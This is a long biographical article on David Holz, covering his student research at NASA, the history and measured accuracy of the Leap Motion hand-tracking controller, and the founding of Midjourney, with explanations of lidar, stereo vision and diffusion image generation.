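# David Holz: from NASA research and Leap Motion to Midjourney

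## Science fairs, mathematics and research at NASA (to 2011)

David Holz is an American inventor who co-founded the hand-tracking company Leap Motion and later founded Midjourney, the lab behind the AI model of the same name, which generates images from written descriptions. Hand tracking uses sensor data to locate a hand and its fingers without the user wearing or holding anything. Before founding either company, Holz took part in school science fairs in Florida, attended Florida Atlantic University, and did student research for NASA and a Max Planck institute. He also began a PhD in applied mathematics in North Carolina but did not finish it. He worked on Leap Motion for most of the 2010s and started Midjourney in 2021.

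### School projects

Most of the public information about Holz's early projects comes from *Will These Guys Kill The Computer Interface As We Know It?*, a July 2013 Popular Science profile based on interviews, so it is largely his own recollection. According to the profile, at around age eight he was building wind tunnels in the family garage from Plexiglas, cardboard and big fans, with balances to measure how paper airplanes behaved. In seventh grade he started on one that he hoped would break the sound barrier, with compressed helium at one end and a vacuum chamber at the other. Engineers run short supersonic tests by letting high-pressure gas rush into a vacuum, so the idea was reasonable enough, but his parents feared for his safety and stopped the project.

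The first record that doesn't rely on Holz's own memory dates from 2001. Society for Science's *David Holz*, an alumni page from the nonprofit behind the big American science fairs, lists him under that year's Discovery Channel Young Scientist Challenge, a contest for middle-school students then in its third year. According to Star-Bulletin's *Hawaii kids advance in science challenge* (2001), 400 semifinalists competed for forty places in Washington, where the winners would take on challenges in renewable energy, genetic mapping and animal conservation alongside Smithsonian scientists. Society for Science's *Discovery Channel Young Scientist Challenge 2001* does not list Holz among the forty finalists or the award winners. He was presumably one of the other 360 semifinalists, but what he entered is unknown.

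Science Service's *The Intel International Science and Engineering Fair 2006 Finalist Directory* (2006) lists Holz in the physics section as a 17-year-old senior at Monarch High School in Coconut Creek, Florida, with a project called "A Compact Approach for the 3D Localization of Sounds". The fair, held in Indianapolis in May 2006, drew 1,482 competitors from 47 countries, regions and territories, a record at the time according to CSRwire's *Top Young Scientists From Around The World Awarded $4 Million In Scholarships* (2006). Holz's entry lacks the directory's symbol for returning finalists, so this was his first time at the international fair. His biographies list no prize from it.

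Only the title of the project survives, but the problem is a standard one. A sound reaches the nearer of two microphones first, and the delay narrows the source down to a curved surface in space. Additional microphones give additional surfaces, and the source lies where they cross. Locating the source in three dimensions this way generally takes at least four microphones. Sound travels at 343 meters per second, so the delay between microphones 20 centimeters apart is at most about 0.6 milliseconds. Placing them closer together shortens the delays and makes timing errors matter more, so a *compact* version is harder. It is unknown whether Holz used arrival times or another cue, such as loudness.

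According to *David Holz*, a biography in the archives of the computer graphics society ACM SIGGRAPH, Holz read Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time* in eighth grade and devised a simple test of general relativity. Popular Science reports that he would send clocks to places at different altitudes around the world and monitor them. The magazine mistakenly calls this a test of special relativity, which concerns the effect of motion on time. Altitude affects time through gravity, which general relativity describes.

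In that theory a clock higher up runs slightly faster, by a fraction of about *gh/c²*, where *g* is the strength of gravity, *h* the difference in height and *c* the speed of light. For a height of one kilometer this is roughly 1.1 × 10⁻¹³, or about 9 nanoseconds a day. The higher clock also moves a little faster as the Earth turns, which slows it, but even at the equator that effect is nearly 300 times smaller. The test is simple in concept but requires atomic clocks, because an ordinary quartz watch can drift by a tenth of a second a day, some ten million times the difference to be measured.

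Nothing suggests that Holz ever ran it. It looks more like an idea he worked out for himself than a project he presented at a fair. It was not the 2006 project, and it was probably not the 2001 one either, because a senior in the spring of 2006 would normally have started eighth grade in the fall of 2001, and the semifinalists for that year's challenge had already been chosen by August.

### Florida, North Carolina and the degrees

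Holz went to college at Florida Atlantic University, according to Popular Science. *Thermodynamic Equilibrium and Photochemical Calculations of Methane on Mars*, a NASA-led research poster by Levine, Summers and colleagues (2009), lists him as an author from the physics department of the Wilkes Honors College, the university's undergraduate honors college in Jupiter, Florida. He then moved to the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill for a PhD.

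Accounts of what Holz studied at Chapel Hill differ, though less than they seem to. Applied mathematics is well supported, appearing in both the Popular Science profile and the biography that Leap Motion published while he was its chief technology officer. Fluid mechanics also appears in the interviews, but in a smaller role. Popular Science mentions a fluid-dynamics project at the university as one of as many as a dozen research projects he took on outside his studies. He told the magazine that the university attracted him partly because its mathematicians had giant wind tunnels and a huge wave pool to work with.

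Later accounts place fluid mechanics in different parts of Holz's career. *A Show Of Hands*, in Outlook Business, says he researched it for NASA, while *LEAP Motion*, a 2019 business-school case by Stern and Nagaraj, says it was the focus of his doctorate. The case includes a warning that it is not a source of data, and it places Holz's undergraduate years at Florida International University, which the Mars poster contradicts. Fluid mechanics is a large branch of applied mathematics, so the doctorate could be correctly described as either, but the first-hand evidence does not show that his thesis was on fluid mechanics.

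The claim of a double degree in mathematics and physics from Chapel Hill is much weaker. It appears, for example, in *David Holz*, a page of online notes that gives no source for it. Holz spent only about a year at the university, as a doctoral student. My best reconstruction would be

 that someone ran together the physics in Florida and the mathematics in North Carolina.

### Lidar and the methane on Mars

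NASA's Langley Research Center, in Hampton, Virginia, works on aeronautics and atmospheric science. Holz studied laser radars and Martian methane there, according to Popular Science. A profile on the people-search site Lessie AI describes his work, in what looks like Holz's own summary, as lidar and atmospheric science for Earth and Mars, split between Langley's science and systems engineering directorates.

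Lidar, the "laser radar" of the magazine profile, measures distance, or the contents of the air, by timing and analyzing reflected laser light. The instrument fires a short pulse and waits for the echo. Because the light travels out and back, the distance is half the speed of light times the delay:

*d = ct/2*

Light covers about 300 meters in a microsecond, so an echo after 1 microsecond means an object about 150 meters away.

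Air gives no single echo. Molecules and dust at every height scatter a little light back, and the instrument records how the return changes over time. A burst of extra light after 20 microseconds, for instance, points to a cloud or a layer of dust 3 kilometers off. To pick out one gas, researchers can fire two wavelengths, one that the gas absorbs strongly and another, close by, that it mostly lets through. Suppose the absorbed beam weakens more than the other by a factor *R* between two heights. The density of the gas between them is then

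*n = ln R / (2 Δσ Δr)*

where *Δr* is the distance between the heights and *Δσ* is the difference in how strongly one molecule absorbs the two wavelengths. The 2 is there for the same reason as before: the light crosses the layer twice.

Lidar can also measure wind, because moving dust shifts the frequency of the light it reflects. With a 2-micron laser, a wind of one meter per second along the beam shifts the frequency by about a million cycles per second. Langley had plans to use lidar this way at Mars. *A Mars-Orbiting 2-Micron LIDAR System to Monitor the Density, Winds and Dust* (Singh, Emmitt and colleagues, 2011) proposed an orbiting instrument and linked it to the problem of landing spacecraft precisely. Joel Levine, the Langley scientist who led the Mars methane poster, is a co-author, but Holz is not. The proposal therefore gives a fair picture of the work going on around Holz, but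 it isn't evidence of what he did himself.

The methane poster is the only research document found from these years with Holz's name on it. It comes from a workshop at the European Space Agency's site in Frascati, Italy, on 25–27 November 2009. The agency's *Abstract Book & Programme* (2009) lists Levine for a three-minute poster talk on the subject. Astronomers had recently reported methane on Mars at up to tens of parts per billion, and the question was where it came from.

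Levine and his co-authors used two kinds of calculation. One was for thermodynamic equilibrium, the mixture that gases would reach if they reacted until nothing changed. At equilibrium, methane would make up about 10⁻¹⁴⁵ of Earth's atmosphere. The measured share is 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, larger by a factor of about 10¹³⁹, because microbes keep producing it. For Mars, Levine and colleagues assumed an atmosphere of 95.32% carbon dioxide at a pressure of 6.4 millibars and got a methane share of less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰ at each of three temperatures. The whole Martian atmosphere has only about 10⁴¹ molecules, so this effectively means no methane. Any methane that telescopes detect there must therefore have a living or geological source.

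The other calculation, a photochemical one, concerned how long methane lasts before sunlight and reactive gases break it down. A long-lived gas has time to spread evenly around the planet. Elsewhere in the European Space Agency's abstract book, the French modelers Lefèvre and Forget put methane's lifetime at 330 years under standard chemistry. Yet the reported methane was patchy and changed with the seasons, which in their model required a lifetime of about 200 days, some 600 times shorter. Either an unknown process was destroying the gas or the observations were wrong.

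The poster ended with ARES, a proposed robotic rocket-powered airplane that would fly about a mile above the Martian surface at 450 miles per hour and measure methane with a mass spectrometer. Getting close to the source mattered because, by the poster's figures, methane 50 kilometers away would already be ten thousand to a hundred thousand times more dilute an hour after a release.

It is impossible to tell how much of this was Holz's work. He is the last of five authors, after another student. *Methane on Mars* (Levine, Summers and Ewell, 2010), the related conference paper on NASA's report server, does not list either student as an author. Searches found no journal paper by Holz on lidar or Mars.

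### The rat brain

The Max Planck work is even less documented. Popular Science places it at the Max Planck Florida Institute, a neuroscience center in Jupiter, the same town as Holz's college. The only description of his task, in the Lessie AI profile, is that he worked on neuroimaging algorithms for the first cell-level map of an entire rat brain.

A rat's brain has around 200 million neurons, far too many to mark by hand. To map them, researchers generally cut the brain into thin slices, photograph each under a microscope, and use software to find the cells and realign the slices in three dimensions. Cells that touch or overlap are hard to separate, and a crude program counts them as one. Holz's algorithms may have handled any part of this process. A search of PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, found nothing on the subject under his name, so his part in the map and the claim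 that it was the first both rest on the profile.

### Intern, contractor or graduate researcher

Sources describe Holz's role at NASA differently. The Mars poster lists him as a "LARSS Student", after Langley's internship program. Leap Motion's biography says he "contracted for" the center. Society for Science's *David Holz*, a second page the nonprofit published about him, as a trustee, uses the same phrase, so the two hardly count as independent sources. The Org's *David Holz*, an entry in an online directory of company staff, lists him as a graduate student researcher at Langley from 2009 to 2011 and a student researcher at Max Planck in 2009 and 2010.

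The poster deserves the most weight because NASA scientists wrote it at the time and had no reason to exaggerate a student's credentials. It lists Holz as an intern from an undergraduate college. "Graduate student researcher" could still fit the later part of the period, after he moved to Chapel Hill, and a contract may have followed the internship. If these guesses are right, each description is accurate for some part of the period.

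The Org lists Holz as starting at Leap Motion in November 2008, two years after he left high school and before either research job. That date can only refer to his early hand-tracking prototype, because he and his co-founder did not decide to form a company until the fall of 2010. Even counting from 2010, his NASA work overlapped with the start-up for some months.

Holz told Popular Science that he was spread thin by then and had to choose. He could finish the doctorate, take a job at NASA and eventually use that position to start a company, or he could start the company right away. He left Chapel Hill without a degree.

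## Leap Motion and hand tracking (2008 to 2021)

Leap Motion, which Holz chose over his doctorate, grew out of frustration with 3D modeling. A mouse moves in only two dimensions, so a user shaping a solid object has to pull at a single point, turn the model and pull again. According to Holz's biography in the ACM SIGGRAPH archives, it takes an hour on a computer to create what a five-year-old can make from clay in five minutes. Holz blamed the interface and wanted a computer that could follow the user's hands.

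A secondhand biography on the website AiTuts (2023) traces the idea to middle school, when Holz first tried 3D modeling, and says he was designing hand-tracking algorithms by the end of high school, which would be around 2006. The prototype dates from 2008, which some sources also give as the company's founding year.

### The prototype and the company

Holz founded OcuSpec in 2010 with Michael Buckwald, a childhood friend from Florida who, according to Outlook Business, had recently sold a start-up called Zazuba.com. They later renamed the company Leap Motion. Buckwald became chief executive and Holz chief technology officer.

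Holz's own dates for Leap Motion are imprecise. In an August 2022 interview, The Verge's *'An engine for the imagination'*, he said the company started "around 2011" and that he ran it for 12 years. He had left by 2021, so the 12 years add up only if they include the time he spent on the prototype. Several profiles also describe him as a doctoral student in North Carolina when he began the work in 2008. They probably date his doctoral studies too early, because the Mars poster still listed him at his Florida college in November 2009.

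Holz and Buckwald spent about 30 minutes setting up the early hardware before each demonstration, as Leap Motion's industrial designer recalls in *Designing the Leap Motion Controller*, a 2013 post on the company's blog. The designer joined in August 2011 as the sixth employee. That summer the team worked out how to fit the components into a box that could rest in the palm of a hand.

### How the controller works

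The finished controller is a USB device about the size of a matchbox that lies on the desk facing up. Three LEDs light the space above it with infrared. A hand in that space reflects some of the light back to two infrared cameras, which take almost 200 frames a second. The controller sends the images to the computer, where Leap Motion's software finds the hand, infers the positions of the palm and fingers in three dimensions, and passes them to whatever program is running.

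The controller relies on stereo vision, which finds the distance of a point from its shift between two cameras' images. The lidar Holz had studied at NASA instead times the light's return, which would be very hard at this range. Light reaches a hand 200 millimeters away and returns in 1.3 nanoseconds, and moving the hand by one millimeter changes that time by less than seven trillionths of a second. Microsoft's first Kinect, a body-tracking sensor for game consoles, projected a known pattern and measured how objects distorted it, whereas Leap Motion's light has no pattern.

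Suppose the cameras sit side by side, a distance *B* apart, and face the same way. A point lies at distance *Z*, offset sideways by *x* from the first camera. In the first image it appears *fx/Z* pixels from the center, where *f* is the focal length of the lens expressed in pixels. In the second image it appears at *f(x − B)/Z*. Subtracting one from the other removes *x* and leaves a shift of *d = fB/Z*, so

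*Z = fB/d*

Take *f* = 400 pixels and *B* = 40 millimeters, which are illustrative values and not the controller's specifications. A shift of 80 pixels then means a distance of 16,000/80 = 200 millimeters. If the software misjudges the shift by one pixel and gets 79, the answer becomes 202.5 millimeters, an error of about 2.5 millimeters. At 600 millimeters the shift is only about 27 pixels, and the same one-pixel mistake costs over 20 millimeters. In general the error is roughly

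*ΔZ ≈ (Z²/fB) Δd*

so tripling the distance makes it nine times larger. This is why a small stereo device works best close up.

Leap Motion advertised an accuracy of about 0.01 millimeters. With the values above, that would require measuring the shift to within 1/250 of a pixel, even at 200 millimeters. Software can measure shifts smaller than a pixel by combining many pixels along the outline of a finger, but this level of precision would be very hard to reach.

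The formula also covers only the points that both cameras can see. When one finger hides another, the software has to estimate the hidden points from general information about hands. Leap Motion never disclosed its full method, and outside researchers could establish little beyond the hardware and the general principle, but they could test the results.

### How accurate it was

*Analysis of the Accuracy and Robustness of the Leap Motion Controller* (Weichert, Bachmann and colleagues, 2013) reported the first such test in the journal *Sensors*, two months before the product went on sale. The team at the Technical University of Dortmund had an industrial robot hold a pen over a pre-release controller and compared the robot's position with the controller's reading. They used pens from 3 to 10 millimeters thick and took 5,000 readings at each fixed position. With the pen still, the average reading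 was within 0.2 millimeters of the true position. When the robot moved the pen between positions, the average error was 1.2 millimeters. The overall average error was 0.7 millimeters, 70 times the advertised figure.

The robot was accurate only to about 0.2 millimeters, so the experiment could not have confirmed an accuracy of 0.01 millimeters even if the controller had achieved it. But the robot's positioning error does not explain why readings of a motionless pen scattered around their own average, typically by about 0.05 millimeters. The controller's accuracy was still very good for a cheap device. Weichert and colleagues cite an error of about 15 millimeters for the Kinect and a tremor of about 0.4 millimeters in young people's hands.

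A pen on a robot is an easier target than a hand, though. Guna, Jakus and colleagues (2014), in *An Analysis of the Precision and Reliability of the Leap Motion Sensor*, found that newer software tracked a stationary pen for only 8 to 10 seconds, apparently because it was now designed to track hand-like shapes. They switched to a plastic arm and tracked its index finger with eight high-speed motion-capture cameras as a reference. They took at least 4,000 samples at each of 37 positions. The standard deviation, a measure of how much repeated readings vary, stayed below 0.5 millimeters everywhere and fell below 0.01 millimeters along one axis at the best position. The device could therefore reach the advertised figure for consistency at best, but consistent readings can still misplace the finger. Guna and colleagues had also chosen the positions partly because tracking was stable there, which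 made the results look better.

The controller did worse in their second experiment. They fixed two sticks into a V and moved it through the space above the controller at about 100 millimeters per second. The tips were fixed 21.36 millimeters apart, so the measured gap should have stayed constant. More than 250 millimeters above the controller, accuracy fell sharply, and many readings were about 5 millimeters too short. The rate of measurement was also uneven. In the stationary tests, their program received an average of 39 positions a second, far below the cameras' frame rate. Guna and colleagues concluded that the controller could not replace a professional tracking system.

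*Evaluation of the Leap Motion Controller as a New Contact-Free Pointing Device*, a follow-up to the Dortmund study, concluded that the sensor's accuracy did not limit people's performance in pointing tasks, because its error for a still target was smaller than hand tremor.

Errors are larger for whole hands. In *Comparative Analysis of the Accuracy and Robustness of the Leap Motion Controller 2* (2025), Matuszczyk, Jedrusiak and colleagues, also from Dortmund, mounted a 3D-printed hand on a robot arm and measured the position of its palm. In the central region the original controller was off by 7.9 to 9.8 millimeters, more than ten times the 0.7-millimeter average from 2013. Part of this error comes from the method, because aligning the controller's coordinates with those of the reference cameras left a typical mismatch of 8 millimeters in that region. Even so, the 2013 average was measured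 with the tip of a pen and is weak evidence of how well the controller followed a hand.

### Funding, launch and disappointing sales

Investors including Andreessen Horowitz and Founders Fund put $1.3 million into OcuSpec in June 2011. Highland Capital Partners led a $12.75 million round in May 2012, and the company raised another $30 million in January 2013. According to Tech Monitor, the third round valued the company at $306 million, before it had sold any finished products to the public.

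Leap Motion unveiled the device on May 21, 2012. That October it began sending about 12,000 units to software developers, because the controller was of little use without programs written for it. The company planned to release the controller in May 2013 but postponed the release to July 22 to run a larger and longer test. It priced the controller at $80 and opened an app store, Airspace, which had more than 200 apps by May 2014. Asus agreed to bundle the controller with some of its computers, and HP built the technology into eleven products. One of the company's venture-capital backers committed $25 million to a fund for businesses using the technology, according to Fortune's *Ex-Apple exec Miller steps down as Leap Motion president* (2014).

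Some reviewers admired the computer vision, while others considered the controller a novelty they would not use for real work. Leap Motion had made 600,000 units before the launch and had sold roughly 500,000 by March 2014, so eight months after the launch it had probably not sold all of its initial stock. At full price, those sales would total $40 million before deducting the retailers' share and manufacturing costs. Investors had put in $44 million by then.

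Fortune reported that Leap Motion's first-year sales fell well short of the company's estimates. In March 2014 the company laid off about 10% of its 120 employees, mostly in sales and marketing. Its president, Andy Miller, moved to a part-time advisory role in April.

### Virtual reality

The company's next software addressed one of the controller's weaknesses. Guna and colleagues had found that the controller usually treated the five fingers of their plastic arm as five separate points and could not tell which was which. Holz described a new model in an interview with the virtual-reality podcast Voices of VR, *David Holz on Leap Motion's camera-based VR input*. It treated the fingers and hand as a single skeleton. Bones keep their length and joints bend only in certain ways, so the visible parts of a hand narrow down where the hidden parts can be. Holz said the hard part was making this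 run fast enough. Developers got a public test version in May 2014.

That August, Leap Motion added a mode for mounting the controller on the front of a virtual-reality headset. Hand tracking makes more sense there than on a desk, because someone wearing a headset cannot see a mouse or keyboard, and the objects they want to handle are already three-dimensional. But the cameras now pointed outward from the user's face, often at the backs of the hands, which can hide the fingers. In February 2016 the company released Orion, software for the existing controller that was designed for headset use. It tracked hands better, though some users still found it failed just often enough to be a poor substitute for a physical controller.

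Leap Motion raised another $50 million in the summer of 2017, bringing its total funding to more than $94 million, according to Road to VR's *Ultrahaptics Acquires Leap Motion for a Reported $30M*.

In 2018 Leap Motion announced Project North Star, a design for an augmented-reality headset, which overlays computer images on the wearer's view. Voices of VR's *AR as the Democratization of Architecture* gives its field of view as 95 degrees wide and 70 degrees high, with 1,600 by 1,440 pixels for each eye. Its hand tracking covered 180 degrees in both directions, so it could follow hands well outside the area where it could display images. The company planned to publish the whole design for others to build and charge a license fee for the hand-tracking software. This avoided the risk of filling another warehouse with hardware, but it made Leap Motion's income depend on other companies selling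 headsets, for which demand was weak. Excitement about virtual reality had peaked in the mid-2010s, according to SiliconANGLE's *Leap Motion sold for fire-sale price of $30M to Ultrahaptics* (2019).

### Apple and the sale to Ultrahaptics

Apple reportedly tried to buy Leap Motion twice, the second time in 2018, according to Engadget's *VR pioneer Leap Motion reportedly sells to UltraHaptics for $30 million*. Tech Monitor cites a Business Insider report that Apple offered $50 million and then walked away, partly because Holz had openly insulted Apple. But a report in The Verge, quoted in MacDailyNews' *After negotiations with Apple fail, Leap Motion sold to Ultrahaptics* (2019), put the price under discussion close to the $30 million that Leap Motion eventually sold for. Neither company confirms the story on record in these accounts, so the claim about Holz's remarks deserves some caution.

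On May 30, 2019, Ultrahaptics, a British company that uses ultrasound to create a sense of touch in mid-air, announced that it was combining with Leap Motion. The products fit together well, since a system has to locate a hand before it can make the hand feel anything. Ultrahaptics (2019) presented the purchase as strategic, but SiliconANGLE's term "fire sale" is fair, because the reported price of $30 million was a tenth of Leap Motion's peak valuation and less than a third of what investors had put in. Ultrahaptics took over the patents and most of the staff, and Buckwald was to leave. The combined company became Ultraleap that September, according to GfxSpeak's *Leap Motion acquired by Ultrahaptics for $30 million*.

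Ultraleap improved the software and released a smaller second controller, which reduced the palm error to 5.2–5.3 millimeters in the 2025 Dortmund tests. In June 2024, the company announced plans to halve its workforce and sell the hand-tracking technology. It was still looking for a buyer that August. Matuszczyk and colleagues named Ultraleap as the controller's maker in December 2025, so a sale had probably not gone through by the start of 2026.

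### When Holz left, and what he thought went wrong

Holz stayed on after Ultrahaptics acquired Leap Motion in 2019, most likely for about two years, though the exact date of his departure is not public. PocketGamer.biz's *VR and AR developer Leap Motion acquired by Ultrahaptics* (2019) reported that he and the engineering staff would join the buyer. The Org lists him at Leap Motion until 2021 and at Midjourney from August of that year.

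His role in those two years is less clear. The Org lists him as chief technology officer for his whole time at Leap Motion, but he cannot have held that post in the combined company. When Ultraleap (2021) named Tom Carter chief executive that August, it said he had been its chief technology officer since founding the company in 2013.

Holz told The Verge that he left because he wanted "a different environment instead of a big venture-backed company". By then Ultraleap had more than 150 employees and had raised several funding rounds, so the description fits both Ultraleap and Leap Motion.

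According to AiTuts's summary, he considers Leap Motion the right product at the wrong time. He thinks it should have come after touchscreens, as their successor or as an addition to them, and that it did not work well enough with Windows programs. The timing argument is weak for phones, since the iPhone was six years old when the controller went on sale, but it makes more sense for desktop computers. Windows 8, the first version of Windows built around touch, had come out only nine months before the controller, and most desktop programs were still designed for a mouse, with small buttons and a cursor that stays put when the user lets go. Having nothing to rest the hand on would have been a problem even with a perfect sensor, and in the tests this one became unreliable toward the edges of its range.

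Holz has also come to distrust fundraising. At a science fair in May 2026, he explained why Midjourney has no investors, saying that raising money can replace the motivation to make money with a motivation to raise more. CEOInterviews published the remarks as *David Holz on venture capital*. The remark did not mention Leap Motion, but it fits that company, which raised its largest round three years after its only mass-market product had missed its sales targets.

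## Founding Midjourney and opening it on Discord (2021 and 2022)

Fortune (2023) dates Midjourney's founding to August 2021. Holz paid for the lab himself. In his talk at the 2026 science fair, which CEOInterviews excerpted, he said he spent all his money until he was at "negative $1,000", and that having nothing left was very motivating.

He had sounded less commercial in August 2022, when he told The Verge that the lab was "not really financially motivated" and under no pressure to sell anything. He wanted a home for the next ten years of projects that mattered and were fun. The two accounts are compatible if he wanted income mainly to stay independent, though he gave the later one in hindsight.

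According to The Information's *'He Doesn't Need VC in His Life'*, venture capitalists pursued Holz from the start, and some sent him terms he had not asked for. Mike Volpi of Index Ventures had dinner with Holz, but said he was "pretty straightforward in his intention to not raise money".

The lab had prominent advisers all the same. Midjourney lists four on its website:

- Jim Keller, who had led chip design at Apple, AMD, Tesla and Intel
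- Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the code-hosting company GitHub
- Philip Rosedale, the founder of the virtual world Second Life
- Bill Warner, the founder of Avid Technology and inventor of nonlinear video editing, which lets editors rearrange footage freely on a computer

The same undated page lists 11 full-time staff and nearly 70 moderators and guides for Discord, the group chat service where Midjourney first ran as a bot, or automated account.

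Holz planned a lab with many projects on the themes of "reflection, imagination, and coordination". Image generation was the first to become well known. He told The Verge that it had become possible because computers had improved at both understanding language and creating images, and combining the two abilities let people make pictures by describing them. His team began testing the technology in September 2021, about a month after Midjourney's founding.

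### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most image generators of this period were diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and makes new images by starting from pure noise. To train one, engineers take a large collection of captioned pictures and spoil them with random noise, by an amount they control:

*xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε*

Here *x₀* is the original picture, as a list of pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, and *xₜ* is the same picture after *t* steps of added noise. The noise, *ε*, is a list of random numbers, one per pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. *ᾱₜ* ("alpha bar") sets the mix of picture and noise. It starts near 1, where the picture is almost clean, and falls toward 0 as *t* grows, until only noise remains. The squares of the two multipliers add to 1, which keeps the spread of the values roughly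 constant.

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.8, *ᾱₜ* is 0.25 and the random number for that pixel is −0.4. The noisy value is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.866 × (−0.4), or about 0.054. The network receives the noisy picture, the step number and the caption, and estimates the noise. The training program compares the estimate with the noise it added and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error. It repeats this for a very large number of pictures and noise levels.

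A good estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the picture, because the formula can run backward:

*x₀ ≈ (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ*

where *ε̂* is the network's estimate. If the network guesses −0.5 for the pixel above, the answer comes out as 0.97 instead of 0.8, so an error of 0.1 in the noise becomes an error of 0.17 in the picture. When *ᾱₜ* is 0.01, the same mistake costs almost 1.0, half the full range from black to white. This is why a diffusion model doesn't jump from noise to a finished image. It makes a rough estimate, removes a little of the noise, and estimates again from the slightly cleaner result, usually over dozens of steps. The early steps settle the layout and the later ones fill in detail.

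The prompt, the written description the user types, steers every step. A separate network turns it into numbers that the noise-removing network takes as input. In one common method, the program estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

*ε̂ = ε₀ + w(ε₁ − ε₀)*

Here *ε₀* is the estimate without the prompt, *ε₁* the estimate with it, and *w* the strength of the steering. When *w* is above 1, pictures follow the prompt more closely but usually vary less.

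### What Midjourney has disclosed about its models

Midjourney's user instructions fit this account well. Its *Seeds* page compares an image's starting point to the random noise on a television screen. A user can fix that starting point by choosing a whole number, the seed, from about 4.3 billion possibilities. *Secret Seeds in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, by Xu, Zhang and Shi, describes the seed as having the same role in diffusion models generally. Older versions of Midjourney also had a "stop" setting that ended the process early and gave softer, less detailed images, which is expected if detail comes last.

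Midjourney has disclosed little about the design of its networks or exactly how it trains them. In July 2022, Vice's *Inside Midjourney, The Generative Art AI That Rivals DALL-E* reported that the company had published nothing about its datasets or methods. (DALL-E is OpenAI's image generator.) Little had changed by 2025, when Midjourney scored 14 out of 100 on a Stanford University transparency index. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, said this was among the lowest scores in the index's history. Stanford CRFM's *Midjourney Transparency Report* gives the company zero on every question about training data and computing power. Midjourney's announced partnership with Google Cloud earned no point because it was unclear whether Google still supplied the computers.

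New disclosure laws then led Midjourney to reveal a little more about its training data. Its *AB2013 Documentation*, published in January 2026 under a California law, describes training on billions of items from the public web, other companies, users and Midjourney's own generated data. The company acknowledges that copyright may protect some of this material and says it relies on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. Midjourney's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the European Union, gives a total of more than a billion images for version 8 of the model. It lists common domain endings such as .com and .org, but not individual websites.

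Neither document has much information about the models of 2022. The European summary covers a much later version and web crawling from 2023 onward. The California statement dates the company's own data collection to 2022, so the tests of September 2021 probably relied on data or models from elsewhere. Holz told The Verge at the time that Midjourney had 12 training datasets, but he did not name them.

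### A request on Discord

In the summer of 2022, new users joined Midjourney's Discord server, entered one of the channels for newcomers and typed "/imagine" followed by a prompt. The bot replied in the same channel with four candidate images, which took shape as everyone watched. Below the images were buttons marked U and V. Goodwin explains in *Synthetic futures* that U, for "upscale", enlarged one of the four and added detail, while V, for "vary", produced new versions of it.

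The four-image grid used computing power sensibly. In the first three versions, each candidate was only 256 pixels on a side, and the standard enlargement was 1,024. The four candidates together therefore had a quarter as many pixels as one enlarged image, and Midjourney did the computationally heavier work of enlargement only on images that someone had chosen.

Everyone in the channel could see the picture and its prompt. Goodwin, a researcher, describes in an article for The Conversation taking over a stranger's prompt or image and refining it to taste. Prompts often named artists and directors such as H. R. Giger and David Lynch.

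Holz chose this arrangement partly because, as he told The Verge, people using Midjourney alone rarely knew what to ask for. They would ask for a dog, perhaps a pink dog, look at the result and leave. In a group, someone would answer "dog" with "space dog" and someone else with "Aztec space dog", and people began to see what was possible. Discord also already had a social network, which Midjourney would have had to build for a phone app.

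Working in public also helped with moderation. Holz said people behaved better when their names appeared on everything they made. But Midjourney sold privacy as an extra, and he acknowledged that some users had paid for it and spent a month making shocking images to post on Twitter. The company banned the words these users favored, including anything close to "photorealistic ultragore". In August 2022 it began letting people add the bot to their own Discord servers, which gave up some advantages of the single shared space.

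### From a thousand testers to open beta

Midjourney released four versions of its model in 2022. Midjourney's *Legacy Features* describes how they differed, and the unofficial timeline in Kev's *All Midjourney Versions (V1-V6) Compared* gives most of the exact dates.

| Version | Release | Candidate images | Midjourney's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2022 | 256 × 256 pixels | Very abstract and painterly, low coherency |
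| 2 | April 12, 2022 | 256 × 256 pixels | Creative and colorful, low coherency |
| 3 | July 25, 2022 | 256 × 256 pixels | Highly creative, moderate coherency |
| 4 | November 5, 2022 (test release) | 512 × 512 pixels | Very high coherency, better small details |

According to Kev, version 1 went to 500 selected people, who could each invite one more. Version 2 added the buttons for varying and enlarging images, and Midjourney began charging around then.

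The Discord server is usually said to have launched on March 14, 2022, which is plausible but hard to confirm. Discord includes the creation time of every server and channel in its ID. The channel where Holz later announced version 4 was created at 03:32 UTC on March 14, which was the evening of March 13 in California. The server's ID dates from January 2, 2020, before the company existed, so Midjourney seems to have reused an older server. The February testers may already have been using it.

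Sources give two dates for the start of the open beta, a test period in which anyone may use an unfinished product, because of time zones. Holz announced a 24-hour trial opening on the night of Monday, July 11. "We don't know if our servers are ready," he wrote, "but we're ready to find out." Vice dates the full opening to Wednesday, July 13, and other accounts date it to July 12. Based on the time encoded in the post's ID number, Midjourney announced the opening on Twitter at 11:41 p.m. on Tuesday, July 12, in California, when it was already Wednesday in New York.

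Version 3 followed within two weeks and added a setting called "stylize", which controlled how strongly the model applied its own style. The Decoder's *Midjourney* quotes the company's warning that at high values the model would start ignoring the user's words. Another setting, "quality", let users get more detail by waiting longer, up to five minutes at the slowest level.

Version 4 was a bigger technical change. Midjourney says it had an entirely new codebase and AI architecture and was trained on a new computing cluster. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney V4 can generate more concrete and realistic AI images*, the company had spent nine months developing that cluster, so the work must have begun around the time version 1 came out. Holz also announced much stricter enforcement of the content rules because the images had become more realistic.

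That was a quick change from August, when he told The Verge that users "can't really force it to make a deepfake right now", except perhaps after 100 hours of trying. He may have been right about version 3, but Fortune reported that by late March 2023 a Midjourney picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket had fooled many people.

### What it cost to run

The free trial covered 25 prompts. After that, users paid $10 a month for 200 prompts (5 cents for each set of four images) or $30 a month for unlimited use. Companies with more than $1 million in annual sales had to pay $600 a year.

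In several interviews that summer, Holz said Midjourney had about ten employees and about a million Discord members. The Decoder's *Midjourney CEO* also reports several hundred thousand customers, who were generating millions of images a day on about 10,000 servers. Holz said the company was already profitable.

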